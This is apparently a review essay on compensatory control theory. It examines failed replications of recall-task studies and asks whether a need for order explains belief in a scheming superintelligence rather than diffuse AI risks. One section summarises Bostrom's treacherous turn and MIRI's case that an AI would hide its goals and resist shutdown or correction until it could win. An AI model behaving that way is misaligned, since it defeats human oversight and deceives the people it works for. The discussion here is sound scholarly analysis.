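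Study 5 is the most relevant to belief in enemies. In Kay's experiment, threatening people's sense of control had raised belief only in a controlling God, so Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt reasoned that people who lack control might be drawn only to conspiracy theories in which somebody is in charge.

To test this, the researchers needed conspiracy theories that differed in how far the goal was control but were otherwise similar. They asked 210 people to write down conspiracy theories they had heard, and drew up a list of 112. Two research assistants rated each conspiracy from 1 to 9 on how far its goal was control. A group of 85 people rated how typical each theory was of conspiracy theories in general, and another 96 rated how likely it was to be true.

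The researchers used these ratings to build seven pairs of theories. The two theories in each pair were about equally typical and believable, but one was rated much higher for control than the other (the averages were 8.21 and 1.71). In one pair, the first theory was that Russia started the hippie movement to weaken American values, and the second was that Russia sent people into space before Yuri Gagarin and that they died there. In another, the first was that governments controlled the weather to help some industries and hurt others, and the second was that Bigfoot was a scientific experiment gone wrong.

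New participants then did the recall task and rated all 14 theories. Recalling a lack of control made no difference to belief in either kind of theory. If people need a controlling agent, it should have increased belief in the theories about control but not in the others. None of the seven pairs showed this pattern when the researchers examined each one separately. Participants found the theories that did not involve control slightly more believable overall, but this difference disappeared once the researchers took gender into account.

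This is a careful test of whether people want somebody to be in charge, but a weaker test of whether they want an enemy. Several theories rated low for control still involve secretive or hostile people, such as the claim that Barack Obama is secretly a Muslim who was not born in Hawaii. The research assistants rated the conspirators' goal, and conspirators can be dangerous without wanting control. Belief in the theories was also very low throughout, at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. A brief writing task might change people's opinion of something they consider possible without persuading them of a claim they find implausible, such as that Bigfoot came out of a laboratory.

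In Study 6, the researchers tested whether people who lack control prefer to rely on a competent government and turn to conspiracy theories only when the government seems to be failing. Participants read about either the well-managed response to Hurricane Irma in 2017 or the badly managed response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Conspiracy thinking did not depend on which response they read about, on whether they had recalled a lack of control, or on the combination of the two.

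*Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (Stojanov and Halberstadt, 2020) combined these experiments with other published and unpublished work, 23 studies in total. The overall effect was d = −0.05, not significantly different from zero. It did not depend on the type of control threat, the type of participants, or whether the comparison group had recalled having control or something neutral. The predicted effect was more likely to appear for specific conspiracy theories than for conspiracies in general, but it did not appear in Studies 4 and 5, which both used specific theories.

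Biddlestone, Green and colleagues reported somewhat more favourable results in a larger meta-analysis, *Reasons to Believe* (2024), which combined 279 studies with more than 137,000 participants. They found a correlation of r = 0.16 between conspiracy beliefs and what they call existential motives, which involve the need to feel safe and in control. Across the motives they examined, the links were weaker in experiments than in surveys but still significant. However, their existential category also includes anxiety and the perception that other groups are threatening, so an experiment that frightens people could contribute to the average without testing the effect of lacking control. The smaller meta-analysis is therefore the better guide to the effect of a control threat.

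### Does the recall task lower perceived control?

The main defence of the theory is that the failed experiments never tested it, because recalling an old event does not make people feel that they lack control now, and so gives them nothing to compensate for.

The God replication provides good evidence that recalling an uncontrollable event did not make participants feel less in control. As a manipulation check, a test of whether the task had its intended effect, Hoogeveen and colleagues asked participants how far they felt in control of their lives. The difference between those who had recalled an uncontrollable event and the others was d = 0.008 in the Netherlands and 0.081 in the United States, with Bayes factors of 8.79 and 4.06 in favour of no difference.

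Participants had followed the instructions, but the uncontrollable events they recalled were not threatening. Americans rated their control over the event at 5.89 out of 7 when they had recalled a controllable one and 2.32 when they had recalled an uncontrollable one. One participant's uncontrollable event was a neighbour quietly paying for everyone's dinner. Seventy people, 8.4% of the sample, could not think of a suitable event, but leaving them out did not change the result.

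Kay's team had reason to expect a check like this to fail even when the task works. Participants in their main 2008 study answered the questions about God first, and if believing in a controlling God restores a sense of order, they might have felt in control again by the time they were asked about control. The team therefore tested the task's effect on perceived control in a separate study. This concern doesn't apply to Hoogeveen's participants, who did not believe more strongly in God after the control threat and so had no restored sense of order to hide a loss of control.

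Bukowski and colleagues analysed what people write about in the recall tasks. In one set of 627 responses, from a version of the task that allows any kind of event, about a third of the people asked to recall a lack of control described trying to do something about the situation. About a fifth described a situation that ended well. The low-control memories were also more negative and more emotional than the high-control ones, so a difference between the groups could come from bad moods instead of a lack of control.

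They then compared three recall tasks in an experiment with 506 Polish participants. In Whitson and Galinsky's task, people could recall any event. In Kay's, they recalled a positive one, and in a task from Rutjens's group, they recalled a negative one and also reflected on the future. All three tasks led people to remember having less control over the event. Whitson and Galinsky's task and the Rutjens group's task also lowered people's general sense of control over their lives, but Kay's did not, which agrees with what Hoogeveen's team had found.

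The other two tasks also have problems. After free recall, the low-control group felt worse and more tired than the high-control group. The negative task was exhausting for everyone, and unusually many people dropped out when asked to think of an unpleasant event they had fully controlled. People who drop out of one group may differ from those who stay, so the groups may no longer be comparable.

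Mood may even reverse the effect. In both experiments in *Lacking Control*, people who had lacked control in negative circumstances saw more illusory patterns, but those who had lacked control in positive circumstances saw far fewer than people who had full control. If so, asking people to recall a happy memory is a poor way to make them look for order.

These findings help protect the theory, but they make Kay's original result harder to explain. Hoogeveen's team used the same task and the same questions, so if the task raised belief in God in 2008 for any reason, it should have done so again. Bukowski and colleagues suggest, for example, that recalling a happy accident makes people think about randomness, which might lead them to look for order in a controlling God. That could support a version of the theory, but if it were right, the replication should have succeeded. The simplest explanation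 of the 2008 result is that it was a chance finding in a very small sample.

The defence also doesn't cover every failure. In Study 1 of *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, participants did Whitson and Galinsky's free recall task and then completed a seven-item scale of how much control they had over their lives. The low-control group averaged 2.64 on a four-point scale and the neutral group 2.96, a difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations, which is larger than most effects in this literature. Yet the low-control group was, if anything, slightly less inclined to believe in conspiracies.

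Answering questions about control might have restored people's sense of control, for instance by reminding them of things they could influence. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt therefore removed the control scale in Study 3 and still found no effect. They also point out that if a short questionnaire can restore a sense of control, people have little need for conspiracy theories to restore it.

Another possible reply, suggested by Bukowski and colleagues, is that free recall makes people feel ineffective rather than making the world seem random, and that these feelings may lead to different responses. But they list blaming others and looking for conspiracies among the likely responses to feeling ineffective, and Study 1 did not find those responses.

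A supporter of the theory could still argue that conspiracy theories are a poor test of it. Most describe malevolent people, and believing in them can make others respect a person less, so someone who needs order has more attractive options. This is a reasonable defence of compensatory control in general, but it is less useful for explaining belief in enemies, who are malevolent by definition.

Finally, a few minutes of writing may be too weak a substitute for unemployment, illness or war. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt report that people who had experienced a series of tornadoes were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about the weather than other conspiracy theories, and that these beliefs had faded three months after the tornado season. Disasters are a much stronger threat than any recall task, but they also bring stress, grief and practical uncertainty, and give people a new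 reason to think about the weather. Studies of disasters therefore cannot isolate the effect of losing control.

### Why people who feel less control believe more

Although the experiments have mostly failed, people who feel less control still tend to hold more of these beliefs in surveys. In the first two studies by Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, the correlation between perceived control and conspiracy thinking was about −0.24 and −0.22, regardless of which event participants had recalled. Van Elk and Lodder found similar links in four of their seven experiments. Hoogeveen's American participants believed somewhat more in a controlling God if they felt less in control, with a Bayes factor of 1,185 in favour of the link. In the Netherlands, the evidence favoured the absence of a link.

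The two sets of results are compatible if lasting powerlessness changes people's beliefs but a brief reminder of it does not. Hoogeveen's team considers this plausible, and adds that Dutch people may get their sense of order from the welfare state instead of God. Alternatively, stress, anxiety or low self-esteem could make a person feel powerless and also make conspiracies seem more likely. Believing in a controlling God or a conspiracy could also make people feel less in control. Hoogeveen and colleagues note that if God controls events, people logically control them less, and Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt cite an experiment in which reading about vaccine conspiracies made participants feel more powerless.

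It is also unclear which correlation the theory predicts. If conspiracy theories restored people's sense of control, believers should feel more in control than they did before, and perhaps as much as everyone else. The negative correlation fits better with a theory in which powerless people look for comfort in conspiracy theories without finding it than with one in which they find it.

Following the same people over time can help show which change comes first. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* used annual surveys from the New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study, a long-running panel of adults chosen at random from across the country. The analysis of control covered 50,339 people. The researchers separated stable differences between people from temporary changes within each person to test whether someone who felt less in control than usual one year would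 believe more in conspiracies than usual the next.

A lower sense of control than usual did predict higher conspiracy belief a year later, but only slightly. The standardised coefficient was −0.04, so a drop of one standard deviation below a person's usual sense of control went with a rise of about 0.04 standard deviations in conspiracy belief. People who believed more in conspiracies than usual also felt less in control a year later, and this link was about as strong (−0.05). A common guideline for analyses of this kind treats 0.03 as small, 0.07 as medium and 0.12 as large.

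Compensatory control theory predicts the first result. If belief restored control for as long as a year, we would expect the opposite of the second. Belief might still bring relief for a few hours or days, which annual surveys would miss. Participants in Sullivan and colleagues' fourth study reported feeling more in control soon after encountering an enemy, so that finding need not conflict with the second result.

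The other needs the researchers examined showed no consistent pattern. Feeling less accepted by others was followed by a very small rise in conspiracy belief, changes in self-esteem had no detectable effect, and people who found their lives more meaningful than usual believed slightly more in conspiracies a year later. So the link with control does not simply reflect a general tendency for unmet needs to lead to conspiracy belief.

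The panel cannot prove that one change caused the other. Someone who loses a job may feel powerless at once and grow suspicious of the authorities later, without the feeling causing the suspicion. The survey also used only one statement to measure conspiracy belief, that the official version of major world events often hides the truth, and two to measure control. One of the control statements, that other people have too much power over important parts of the participant's life, is already close to a suspicion about the powerful. Most of the surveys took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government was actually restricting what people could do.

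### What this means for the enemy studies

None of the tests described above repeated the enemy studies of 2010 or the scapegoating studies of 2012. Bukowski and colleagues' overview of replication attempts includes no repeats of them either, but it covers only studies that used recall tasks. Sullivan's team mostly used other methods, such as statements about disease and unemployment or an essay about the government, so the criticisms of the recall task do not apply directly to the enemy studies.

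The concern about small samples applies to these experiments. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt calculated that if the true effect of a control threat on conspiracy belief is of average size for psychology, the experiment by Sullivan's team had a power of only 0.18. They probably meant the voting machine study, the one that measured belief in a plot. By the same calculation, one of Whitson and Galinsky's experiments had a power of 0.17. Two studies that found no effect had more power, at 0.52 and 0.88.

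If each of the four 2010 studies had a power of 0.18, the chance that all four would succeed was about one in a thousand. Either the effect of a control threat on beliefs about enemies is much larger than average, or the published results are too favourable. The first is possible, since people may change their minds about a personal rival more easily than about God. But the effects that other researchers have tried to reproduce also looked large in small samples.

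The most similar later experiments offer little support for the original findings. Study 6 of Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt resembles the third enemy study, in which participants blamed a personal enemy more after reading about an incompetent government. In Study 6, reading about the government's failures after Hurricane Katrina did not make participants more inclined to believe in conspiracies. However, the study measured beliefs about powerful groups in general, and most Americans already knew how the government had handled Katrina, so participants may have learned nothing new from the passage.

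Van Elk and Lodder ran two experiments on agent detection and found no evidence that people who lack control start to perceive agents who are not there. In a virtual-reality experiment, Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting feeling of threat and agency detection*, also did not confirm that people are more likely to detect an agent falsely when they expect it to be dangerous. These results do not count directly against Sullivan's, which concerned enemies that participants already had in mind.

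A direct replication of the enemy studies would be more informative than any of these comparisons. If the true effect is d = 0.379, a replication with two groups would need about 110 people in each for a power of 0.8. Replicating the first enemy study would take considerably more people, because its main finding was that a reminder of hazards affected some people more than others, and a difference between two effects is harder to detect than a single effect.

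## Whether a scheming superintelligence fits the theory

Even if a large replication confirmed that people who lack control credit their enemies with more influence, the finding would still be about personal rivals and political opponents. Anyone who applies it to AI also has to show that belief in a scheming superintelligence can comfort people the way belief in a human enemy supposedly does, and that belief in AI risks without an enemy cannot.

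### Two kinds of AI risk

An agentic AI adversary is an AI system that has goals of its own, hides them and acts against people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described one in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In an extract from it, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines that driverless vehicles and military robots cause fewer accidents as they become smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general system in a closed environment and release it after it behaves well.

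In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, the AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Its good test results were weak evidence of safety, because a system that planned to strike later would have behaved just as well. Some treacherous turns involve less deception. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and makes money until it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It becomes a schemer only if it conceals this idea until nobody can stop it.

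The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, explains in *The Problem* why it expects such deception. It argues that an AI able to carry out long and complex tasks will pursue its goals persistently, and that current training methods cannot ensure those goals are the ones its developers intended. Such an AI would have a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals, since either would prevent it from achieving its current goals. If it were also much smarter than people, MIRI expects it would make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it could win. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares made a similar case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they consider loss of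 control the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

Diffuse AI risk is harm from AI that no single agent intends. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse, in which somebody uses AI unethically, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to one person or system that could have behaved differently. They added structural risks, which would remain much the same even if any one agent had behaved better. They compared these to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

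One of their examples is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made it easier to track submarines and missiles, governments might fear losing that ability and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. A war could then start without any AI system malfunctioning or anyone misusing one.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a larger harm of this kind, in which humanity loses its influence without any coordinated attempt to take it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they depend on people's work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Firms that replace workers with better and cheaper AI would outcompete those that don't, and people would lose most of their income and therefore their influence as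 consumers. A state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to represent its citizens. Firms could also use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, making the process harder to reverse.

An accident can involve either an agentic AI adversary or a diffuse risk. The developers of a scheming AI would presumably not want it to harm anyone, so the harm would be an accident under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition. But the AI itself would be acting against people on purpose. A risk is diffuse only if no agent, human or artificial, is working towards the harm. A self-driving car that misreads the road is therefore a diffuse risk, but a system that hides its goals from its developers is an adversary, even if the developers meant well.

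### Losing control of AI and feeling out of control

Writers on AI and psychologists use "loss of control" to mean different things. In writing about AI, the phrase usually means that people can no longer constrain what an AI system does, which could be true even if nobody noticed. Psychologists mean low perceived control, a feeling that a person can have for reasons unrelated to AI.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that many authors write about losing control without explaining what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI disrupted a supply chain they depended on. Control is also relative, since one group can lose it while another keeps it. But the definition is still about people's actual abilities,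 so it differs from perceived control, which depends on what they believe they can do.

People's sense of control over their own lives can differ from humanity's control over events. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version of disempowerment in which the economy booms and people stay wealthy while their share of economic influence shrinks. People living through it might feel in control of their lives long after humanity had lost much of its ability to steer events. Someone with a serious illness and an insecure job may feel powerless without thinking about AI at all.

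A survey question about whether humanity will lose control of AI therefore cannot measure perceived control. Researchers who used it that way would find that people worried about AI feel powerless, but only because they had counted the worry as powerlessness. Even with a proper measure, the belief could cause the feeling, since someone who becomes convinced that AI will overpower humanity may feel less in control.

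### The argument in five premises

The argument that a need for order draws people to the idea of a scheming AI has five premises:

1. People who find the idea of a scheming superintelligence compelling feel short of control.
2. Feeling short of control makes people believe more strongly in powerful agents.
3. A hostile agent can make the world seem orderly again, as a helpful one can.
4. A scheming superintelligence is a hostile agent of the right kind.
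5. Diffuse AI risks offer no such relief.

If all five were true, they would explain why some people find a scheming AI easier to believe in than harm that nobody intends, but they would not show that the need for order was the main reason, or that it mattered more than the arguments Bostrom and MIRI give.

Premise 1 needs survey evidence about people's views on AI, and the experiments behind premise 2 have mostly failed to replicate in larger samples. The last three premises concern what sort of belief could bring relief, so they can be examined without settling the first two. The most direct support for premise 3 is the 2010 study in which people who encountered an ambiguous enemy saw less random danger and felt more in control.

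### What restored control looks like

A belief compensates for lost control only if it makes people who feel powerless feel more in control. To test this, researchers have to vary both people's sense of control and the belief, and measure how much control people feel afterward. In *Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition*, Greenaway, Louis and Hornsey (2013) did this with the belief that some people can psychically foresee the future.

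In their first experiment, 85 students recalled a time when they had control or a time when they had none, then rated four statements about psychics and horoscopes. On a scale from 1 to 7, belief averaged 2.75 among those who recalled having no control and 2.17 among the others (p = 0.029). Both averages indicate disbelief, so recalling a lack of control seems to have made students reject precognition less firmly without making them believe in it.

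The second experiment tested the reverse effect, of belief in precognition on people's sense of control. Its 53 participants read the abstract of either a paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem that reported evidence for precognition or a rebuttal. Those who read Bem's abstract felt more in control of their lives (5.37 against 4.75 out of 7, p = 0.046). But nobody read a neutral text, so the rebuttal may have lowered people's sense of control instead of Bem's abstract raising it.

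The third experiment combined the two designs and added a neutral text about monkeys that distinguish members of their own group from outsiders. The table shows the 132 students' average perceived control, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the students read | After recalling a lack of control | After recalling control |
|---|---|---|
| Precognition exists | 5.76 | 5.18 |
| Precognition does not exist | 5.19 | 5.36 |
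| Monkeys recognise outsiders | 5.21 | 5.49 |

Among students who had recalled a lack of control, those who read that precognition exists felt more in control than those who read either of the other texts. Among students who had recalled being in control, the text made no significant difference. A belief that compensates for lost control should produce this pattern, because it should mainly help people who feel they lack control.

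The evidence is still thin. Each average is based on only about 22 students, and the key p-values lie between 0.02 and 0.05. It is also unclear whether the students had lost any sense of control to restore. Among those who read about monkeys, students who had recalled a lack of control felt only slightly less in control than the others, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.26). The students who seemed to benefit from precognition ended up feeling more in control than any other group, which goes beyond restoring lost control.

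Even if the result is real, precognition is an unusually favourable case for the theory. Greenaway and colleagues chose it because someone who knew the future could use that knowledge, for instance to win a bet or avoid an accident. They also cite survey evidence that believers in precognition tend to feel more in control than other people. Believers in conspiracies tend to feel less in control, and a scheming AI is more like a conspiracy than a useful psychic ability.

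### How a superintelligence differs from other enemies

People in the enemy studies thought about opponents who wished them harm. MIRI expects a superintelligence to be indifferent to people, and compares this to how people destroy the crabgrass on a construction site without hating it, because they want the land. Strictly speaking, believing in such a machine would not be enemyship.

A superintelligence's indifference to people may not matter much for restoring order. An enemy seems orderly because it has a plan, and a machine that pursued one goal without distraction would be more consistent than a jealous colleague. But indifference may matter for blame and anger. Scapegoats are supposed to seem malicious as well as capable, and an enemy seems to restore people's sense of control when it makes them angry and not merely afraid. It is hard to stay angry at something that bears no ill will.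 People may imagine a hateful machine anyway, and MIRI warns that it is tempting to assume AI systems have human-like goals. Researchers would have to ask people what they picture before applying the findings on enemies.

A bigger difference is that a personal enemy can explain things that have already gone wrong. Someone whose computer files vanish can suspect a rival, which makes the loss seem less random. A superintelligence that does not exist yet cannot have deleted anyone's files or spread a disease. For most people, believing in one adds a new danger without making existing dangers seem less random, so it should bring no relief.

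Belief in a future superintelligence could reduce one kind of uncertainty, uncertainty about AI. A person who worries vaguely about what AI will do to jobs, elections and children may find it simpler to believe that all of it leads to one event with one cause. MIRI similarly argues that many different paths lead to catastrophe. If the belief brings relief in this way, it should make the future of AI seem less random without changing how people perceive the risk of floods and infections. Premise 4 is plausible only in this restricted form, so the AI case is narrower than the enemy studies suggest.

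### An enemy nobody can defeat

Becker thought a powerful foe was comforting because people could define it, analyse it and perhaps defeat it. A superintelligence would be hard to define, analyse or defeat. MIRI thinks it is impossible today to predict specifically what one would do, and Bostrom thinks it would be "hubristic" to assume people could anticipate its strategies. Watching it closely would not help, because a schemer behaves like a helpful machine until it is too late.

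People also could not expect to win against a superintelligence. MIRI compares humanity's position to that of someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program that beats every human player. It suggests that a superintelligence would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. The sixth chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is titled "We'd Lose", and its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, calls any attempt to counter or contain superintelligent AIs a "dicey affair". Believing in such an opponent might well make a person feel less in control. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that in 2022 a MIRI co-founder announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that the organisation's new strategy was "death with dignity", which does not suggest a renewed sense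 of control.

Research on conspiracy theories supports this objection. For *The Effects of Anti-Vaccine Conspiracy Theories on Vaccination Intentions* (2014), Jolley and Douglas gave 246 Americans material supporting the claim of a vaccine conspiracy, material refuting it, or neither. Those who read the supporting material were less willing to vaccinate an imaginary child than either other group. The researchers attributed part of this difference to feelings of powerlessness. *The social consequences of conspiracism* (2014), also by Jolley and Douglas, reports that conspiracy theories about climate change made people less willing to reduce their carbon footprint, partly because the theories made them feel uncertain and powerless to affect the climate.

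Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017) reviewed this literature in *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* and concluded that conspiracy belief may be "more appealing than satisfying". People seem to turn to conspiracy theories when they feel anxious or powerless, but exposure to them lowers people's sense of autonomy and control. In *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt similarly judged conspiracy beliefs unsuitable for compensating for threats to control.

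A defender of the theory can reply that people may take comfort from order without having any power themselves. Believers in a controlling God do not expect to overrule God. A beginner who plays Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can be sure who will win, and somebody who wanted certainty above all might prefer a known outcome, even a loss, to an uncertain one. The vaccine study is compatible with this reply. It measured powerlessness over vaccines, with statements such as "my actions will not stop the negative outcomes of immunizations", whereas participants in the enemy studies reported how much control they had over their lives. An enemy could reduce the control people feel over one threat while making the rest of life seem more orderly.

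The findings on uncertainty are harder for the defender to explain. If believing in a hidden enemy comforts people by making the world seem more predictable, a persuasive case for one should make them feel more certain. But in experiments that Douglas and colleagues reviewed, persuasive cases for conspiracy theories about vaccines and climate change made people feel less certain. This suggests that the theories, besides failing to give people a sense of power, also failed to make the world seem more orderly.

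But these experiments mostly involved students and survey panellists who were not especially threatened or inclined to believe in conspiracies. A sceptic who reads an unsettling theory would be expected to become more uncertain, because they now have two rival accounts to choose between, while a convinced believer has only one. Douglas and colleagues accept that conspiracy theories may benefit alienated or disadvantaged people where they don't benefit others, and describe one experiment in which the theories protected people's satisfaction with society after a threat to its legitimacy. As in the third precognition experiment, the belief seemed to help people who had just faced a threat.

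People could also still stop a superintelligence before anyone builds it. MIRI argues that they can avert catastrophe by halting development, and proposes an international "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down advanced AI projects. The theory would therefore predict more comfort from believing in a superintelligence that humanity can still prevent than from believing in one whose arrival seems certain. A study of perceived control should separate campaigners who expect a ban to succeed from fatalists who expect to die, even though the two groups may agree entirely about what a superintelligence would do.

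On balance, the evidence suggests that hearing about an unbeatable hidden enemy makes the average person feel worse. It is unclear whether it helps people who already feel powerless. So premise 3 may hold for a rival people can understand but not for a superintelligence.

### Predictions in opposite directions

Another problem with using compensatory control theory to explain fear about AI is that it would explain trust in AI just as easily. Greenaway and colleagues mention a "long list" of compensatory strategies and add precognition to it. They also include belief in progress, citing a 2010 paper by Rutjens's group. The table applies some of these strategies to AI.

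| After losing a sense of control, a person might | How the theory could explain it |
|---|---|
| Believe more strongly in a scheming superintelligence | A powerful enemy makes events less random |
| Trust a benevolent AI to solve the world's problems | The AI is an external source of control |
| Have more faith in regulators | The state is an external source of control |
| Expect technology to make life steadily better | Progress gives the future a direction |
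| Expect AI to replace one occupation after another on schedule | A fixed sequence is predictable, even if unpleasant |
| Learn to use AI tools at work | New skills bolster personal agency |

If every row would confirm the theory, the result in the first row would be only weak evidence for it. Suppose researchers found that a control threat increased belief in a scheming AI. That would be evidence that perceived control affects beliefs about AI. But if the theory made greater trust in AI an equally likely response, the result would not have followed from the theory, and researchers would still have to explain why people came to believe in a scheming AI instead of trusting AI more.

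Defenders answer that the theory does predict which source of order people will choose, because the choice depends on what else is available. For example, people blamed an enemy more when their government seemed incompetent. By this reasoning, people who feel powerless would look to regulators if they trust their government, or put their faith in a helpful AI if they trust AI companies. Only those who trust neither would believe in a scheming AI.

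Compensatory control theory predicts that distrust of regulators and companies makes a larger difference to fear of AI among people who feel powerless. Distrustful people also have an ordinary reason to fear AI, since they doubt that anyone will catch a dangerous system in time. That reason should apply whether or not they feel in control, so a link between distrust and fear would not be enough to support the theory. A study would also need to find that the link is stronger among people who feel powerless.

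The closest existing test, the Hurricane Katrina experiment on conspiracy beliefs, found no such difference. The reply that people turn elsewhere when their usual sources of order fail them also doesn't explain why they would choose a scheming AI over God, a horoscope or a human enemy.

### Control through a group

Group-based control theory, a rival to compensatory control theory, explains why people who feel powerless might join a campaign against superintelligence, and it doesn't assume that the enemy comforts them. It holds that people who cannot feel in control as individuals try to feel in control as members of a group that can act. *To change, but not to preserve!* (Stollberg, Fritsche and Jonas, 2024) contrasts this with compensatory control theory, in which people rely on something outside themselves. People's own group is part of who they are, so they can do through it what they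 cannot do alone. Stollberg and colleagues expect people to seek control through a group first and to look for order elsewhere only when acting seems futile.

The two theories make different predictions about social change. Compensatory control theory implies that people who lack control will resist change because it is unpredictable. Group-based control theory implies that they will support a change if their group wants it, because a group that changes the world shows that it can act. Stollberg and colleagues tested these predictions in two experiments with 177 and 178 students. In the first, German students wrote about two aspects of their lives that made them feel either helpless or powerful. They then read three proposals about university matters such as student mobility. Apparently, 82% of German students supported one proposal, while opinion on the other two was divided. Some participants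 read that the proposals would change current practice, and others that they would preserve it.

Students who had written about helplessness followed their group's opinion more closely, but only when the proposal was presented as bringing change. In the first experiment, this held only for those who identified strongly with German students. The proposals' content was the same in both versions, so the effect depended on whether the group seemed to be changing something.

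An AI campaign could therefore make people feel more in control whatever danger it opposed. Someone might get the same benefit from a movement to ban superintelligence, a union that resists automation or a group that fights police use of face recognition. If so, a lack of control might explain why people become active but not which AI risk they believe in. The objection that a superintelligence is an undefeatable enemy would also be weaker, since a person who could never defeat one alone may still feel that a movement can stop it from being built.

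A movement would have to seem able to act, however, and Stollberg and colleagues argue that people judge this by whether a group has a goal of its own, acts visibly and has discernible effects. MIRI's goal of an effective worldwide ban is demanding, and if AI companies pressed ahead year after year, the campaign might come to seem powerless itself. It is also unclear whether a ban would count as change. Campaigners could present it as a change of course or as a way to keep the world in human hands, and according to these results only the first description should appeal more to people who feel they have little control.

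Group-based control theory has problems of its own. None of the five studies in *Norm vigilance in reaction to control threat* (Czepluch, Jugert and Fritsche, 2026) convincingly supported an extension of the theory, which holds that people who lack control pay closer attention to their group's norms. The first study is weak evidence either way, because most of its 117 participants remembered nearly all the norms, which left little room for improvement. The separate claim that people conform more after their sense of control is threatened also rests on tasks in which people briefly write about feeling helpless, and such tasks have a poor record in direct replications of related work.

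### Culprits other than AI

The five-premise argument compares a scheming AI with risks that have no culprit, so it leaves out people who use AI to do harm. A company that secretly manipulates its customers with AI, or a state that uses AI to spy on its citizens, is also an agent with a plan. Such culprits fit the enemy studies better than a superintelligence does, because people understand greed and the desire for power, can be angry at a chief executive, and can hope to defeat a company in court or a government at an election. Human culprits also exist already, so they can explain harm that has happened.

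So if a need for order shaped beliefs about AI, it should lead people to believe in human misuse of AI more readily than in a scheming superintelligence. A defender could respond that a superintelligence explains more of the future than any one company, or that people who depend on their government for a sense of order would rather not see that government as an enemy. Both are possible, but neither follows from the experiments, so a preference for the scheming AI over the human villain would need some other explanation.

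Accidents are also a problem for premise 5, because people often find someone to blame for them. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes "accidents" and still blame Boeing. To Shah, by contrast, "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a fatal crash in 2018 in which an Uber self-driving car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off its emergency braking. The engineers worried that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to draw attention to incentives, but a reader who wanted a culprit could blame the engineers, the executive or the company.

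Gradual disempowerment is harder to blame on anyone, and Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. By the logic of premise 5, it should be among the least comforting AI risks. But the story is orderly. Kulveit and colleagues set it out in six claims, each leading to the next, and explain changes in the economy, culture and the state by one mechanism, the falling need for human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes the process as a "systemic drift" that cannot effectively be reversed. A person who wanted a predictable future could find a bleak one here.

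Premise 5 is therefore too strong, because diffuse risks differ in how much order they offer, and some offer a good deal without any agent. A weaker claim may still hold, that people who lack control prefer a story they can easily follow and that an enemy is one way to provide one. Testing this claim would require comparing a scheming AI with a diffuse risk that is equally easy to follow, because otherwise people might choose the scheming AI only because its story is clearer.

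Critics of the superintelligence scenario can also have a villain in mind. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. They object that the papers mostly treat AI as a stand-alone agent and ignore the investment, chips and politics it depends on. They want more attention to present harms and to how AI is embedded in society, which sounds like a preference for diffuse explanations. But they also write that powerful corporations promote talk of superhuman AI to raise their own value, and that these companies "hold the reins to steer the hype machine".

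Leggett's paper, one of the few they praise, compares an AI beyond human control to capitalism and describes a "corporate market machine" that is already better than any human at manipulating and controlling individuals. No one person designed or runs this machine, so the harm is diffuse, but Leggett writes about it as though it were an adversary. A reader could come to believe in a powerful, hidden and hostile force without believing in superintelligence.

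Bareis and colleagues may be right about the companies, and MIRI about superintelligence. A need for a culprit could lead a person to either side of the dispute equally well, so it would not by itself explain why somebody fears a scheming AI more than a technology company. The explanation would have to include something on which the two sides differ, such as what they have read, whom they trust or how capable they expect AI to become.

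## How people rank AI risks, and whether felt control matters

The five-premise argument assumes that people find a scheming superintelligence easier to believe in than harm that nobody intends, and is meant to explain why. Surveys of the general public suggest that most people don't, although few of these surveys included a direct question about a scheming AI.

### What the public worries about

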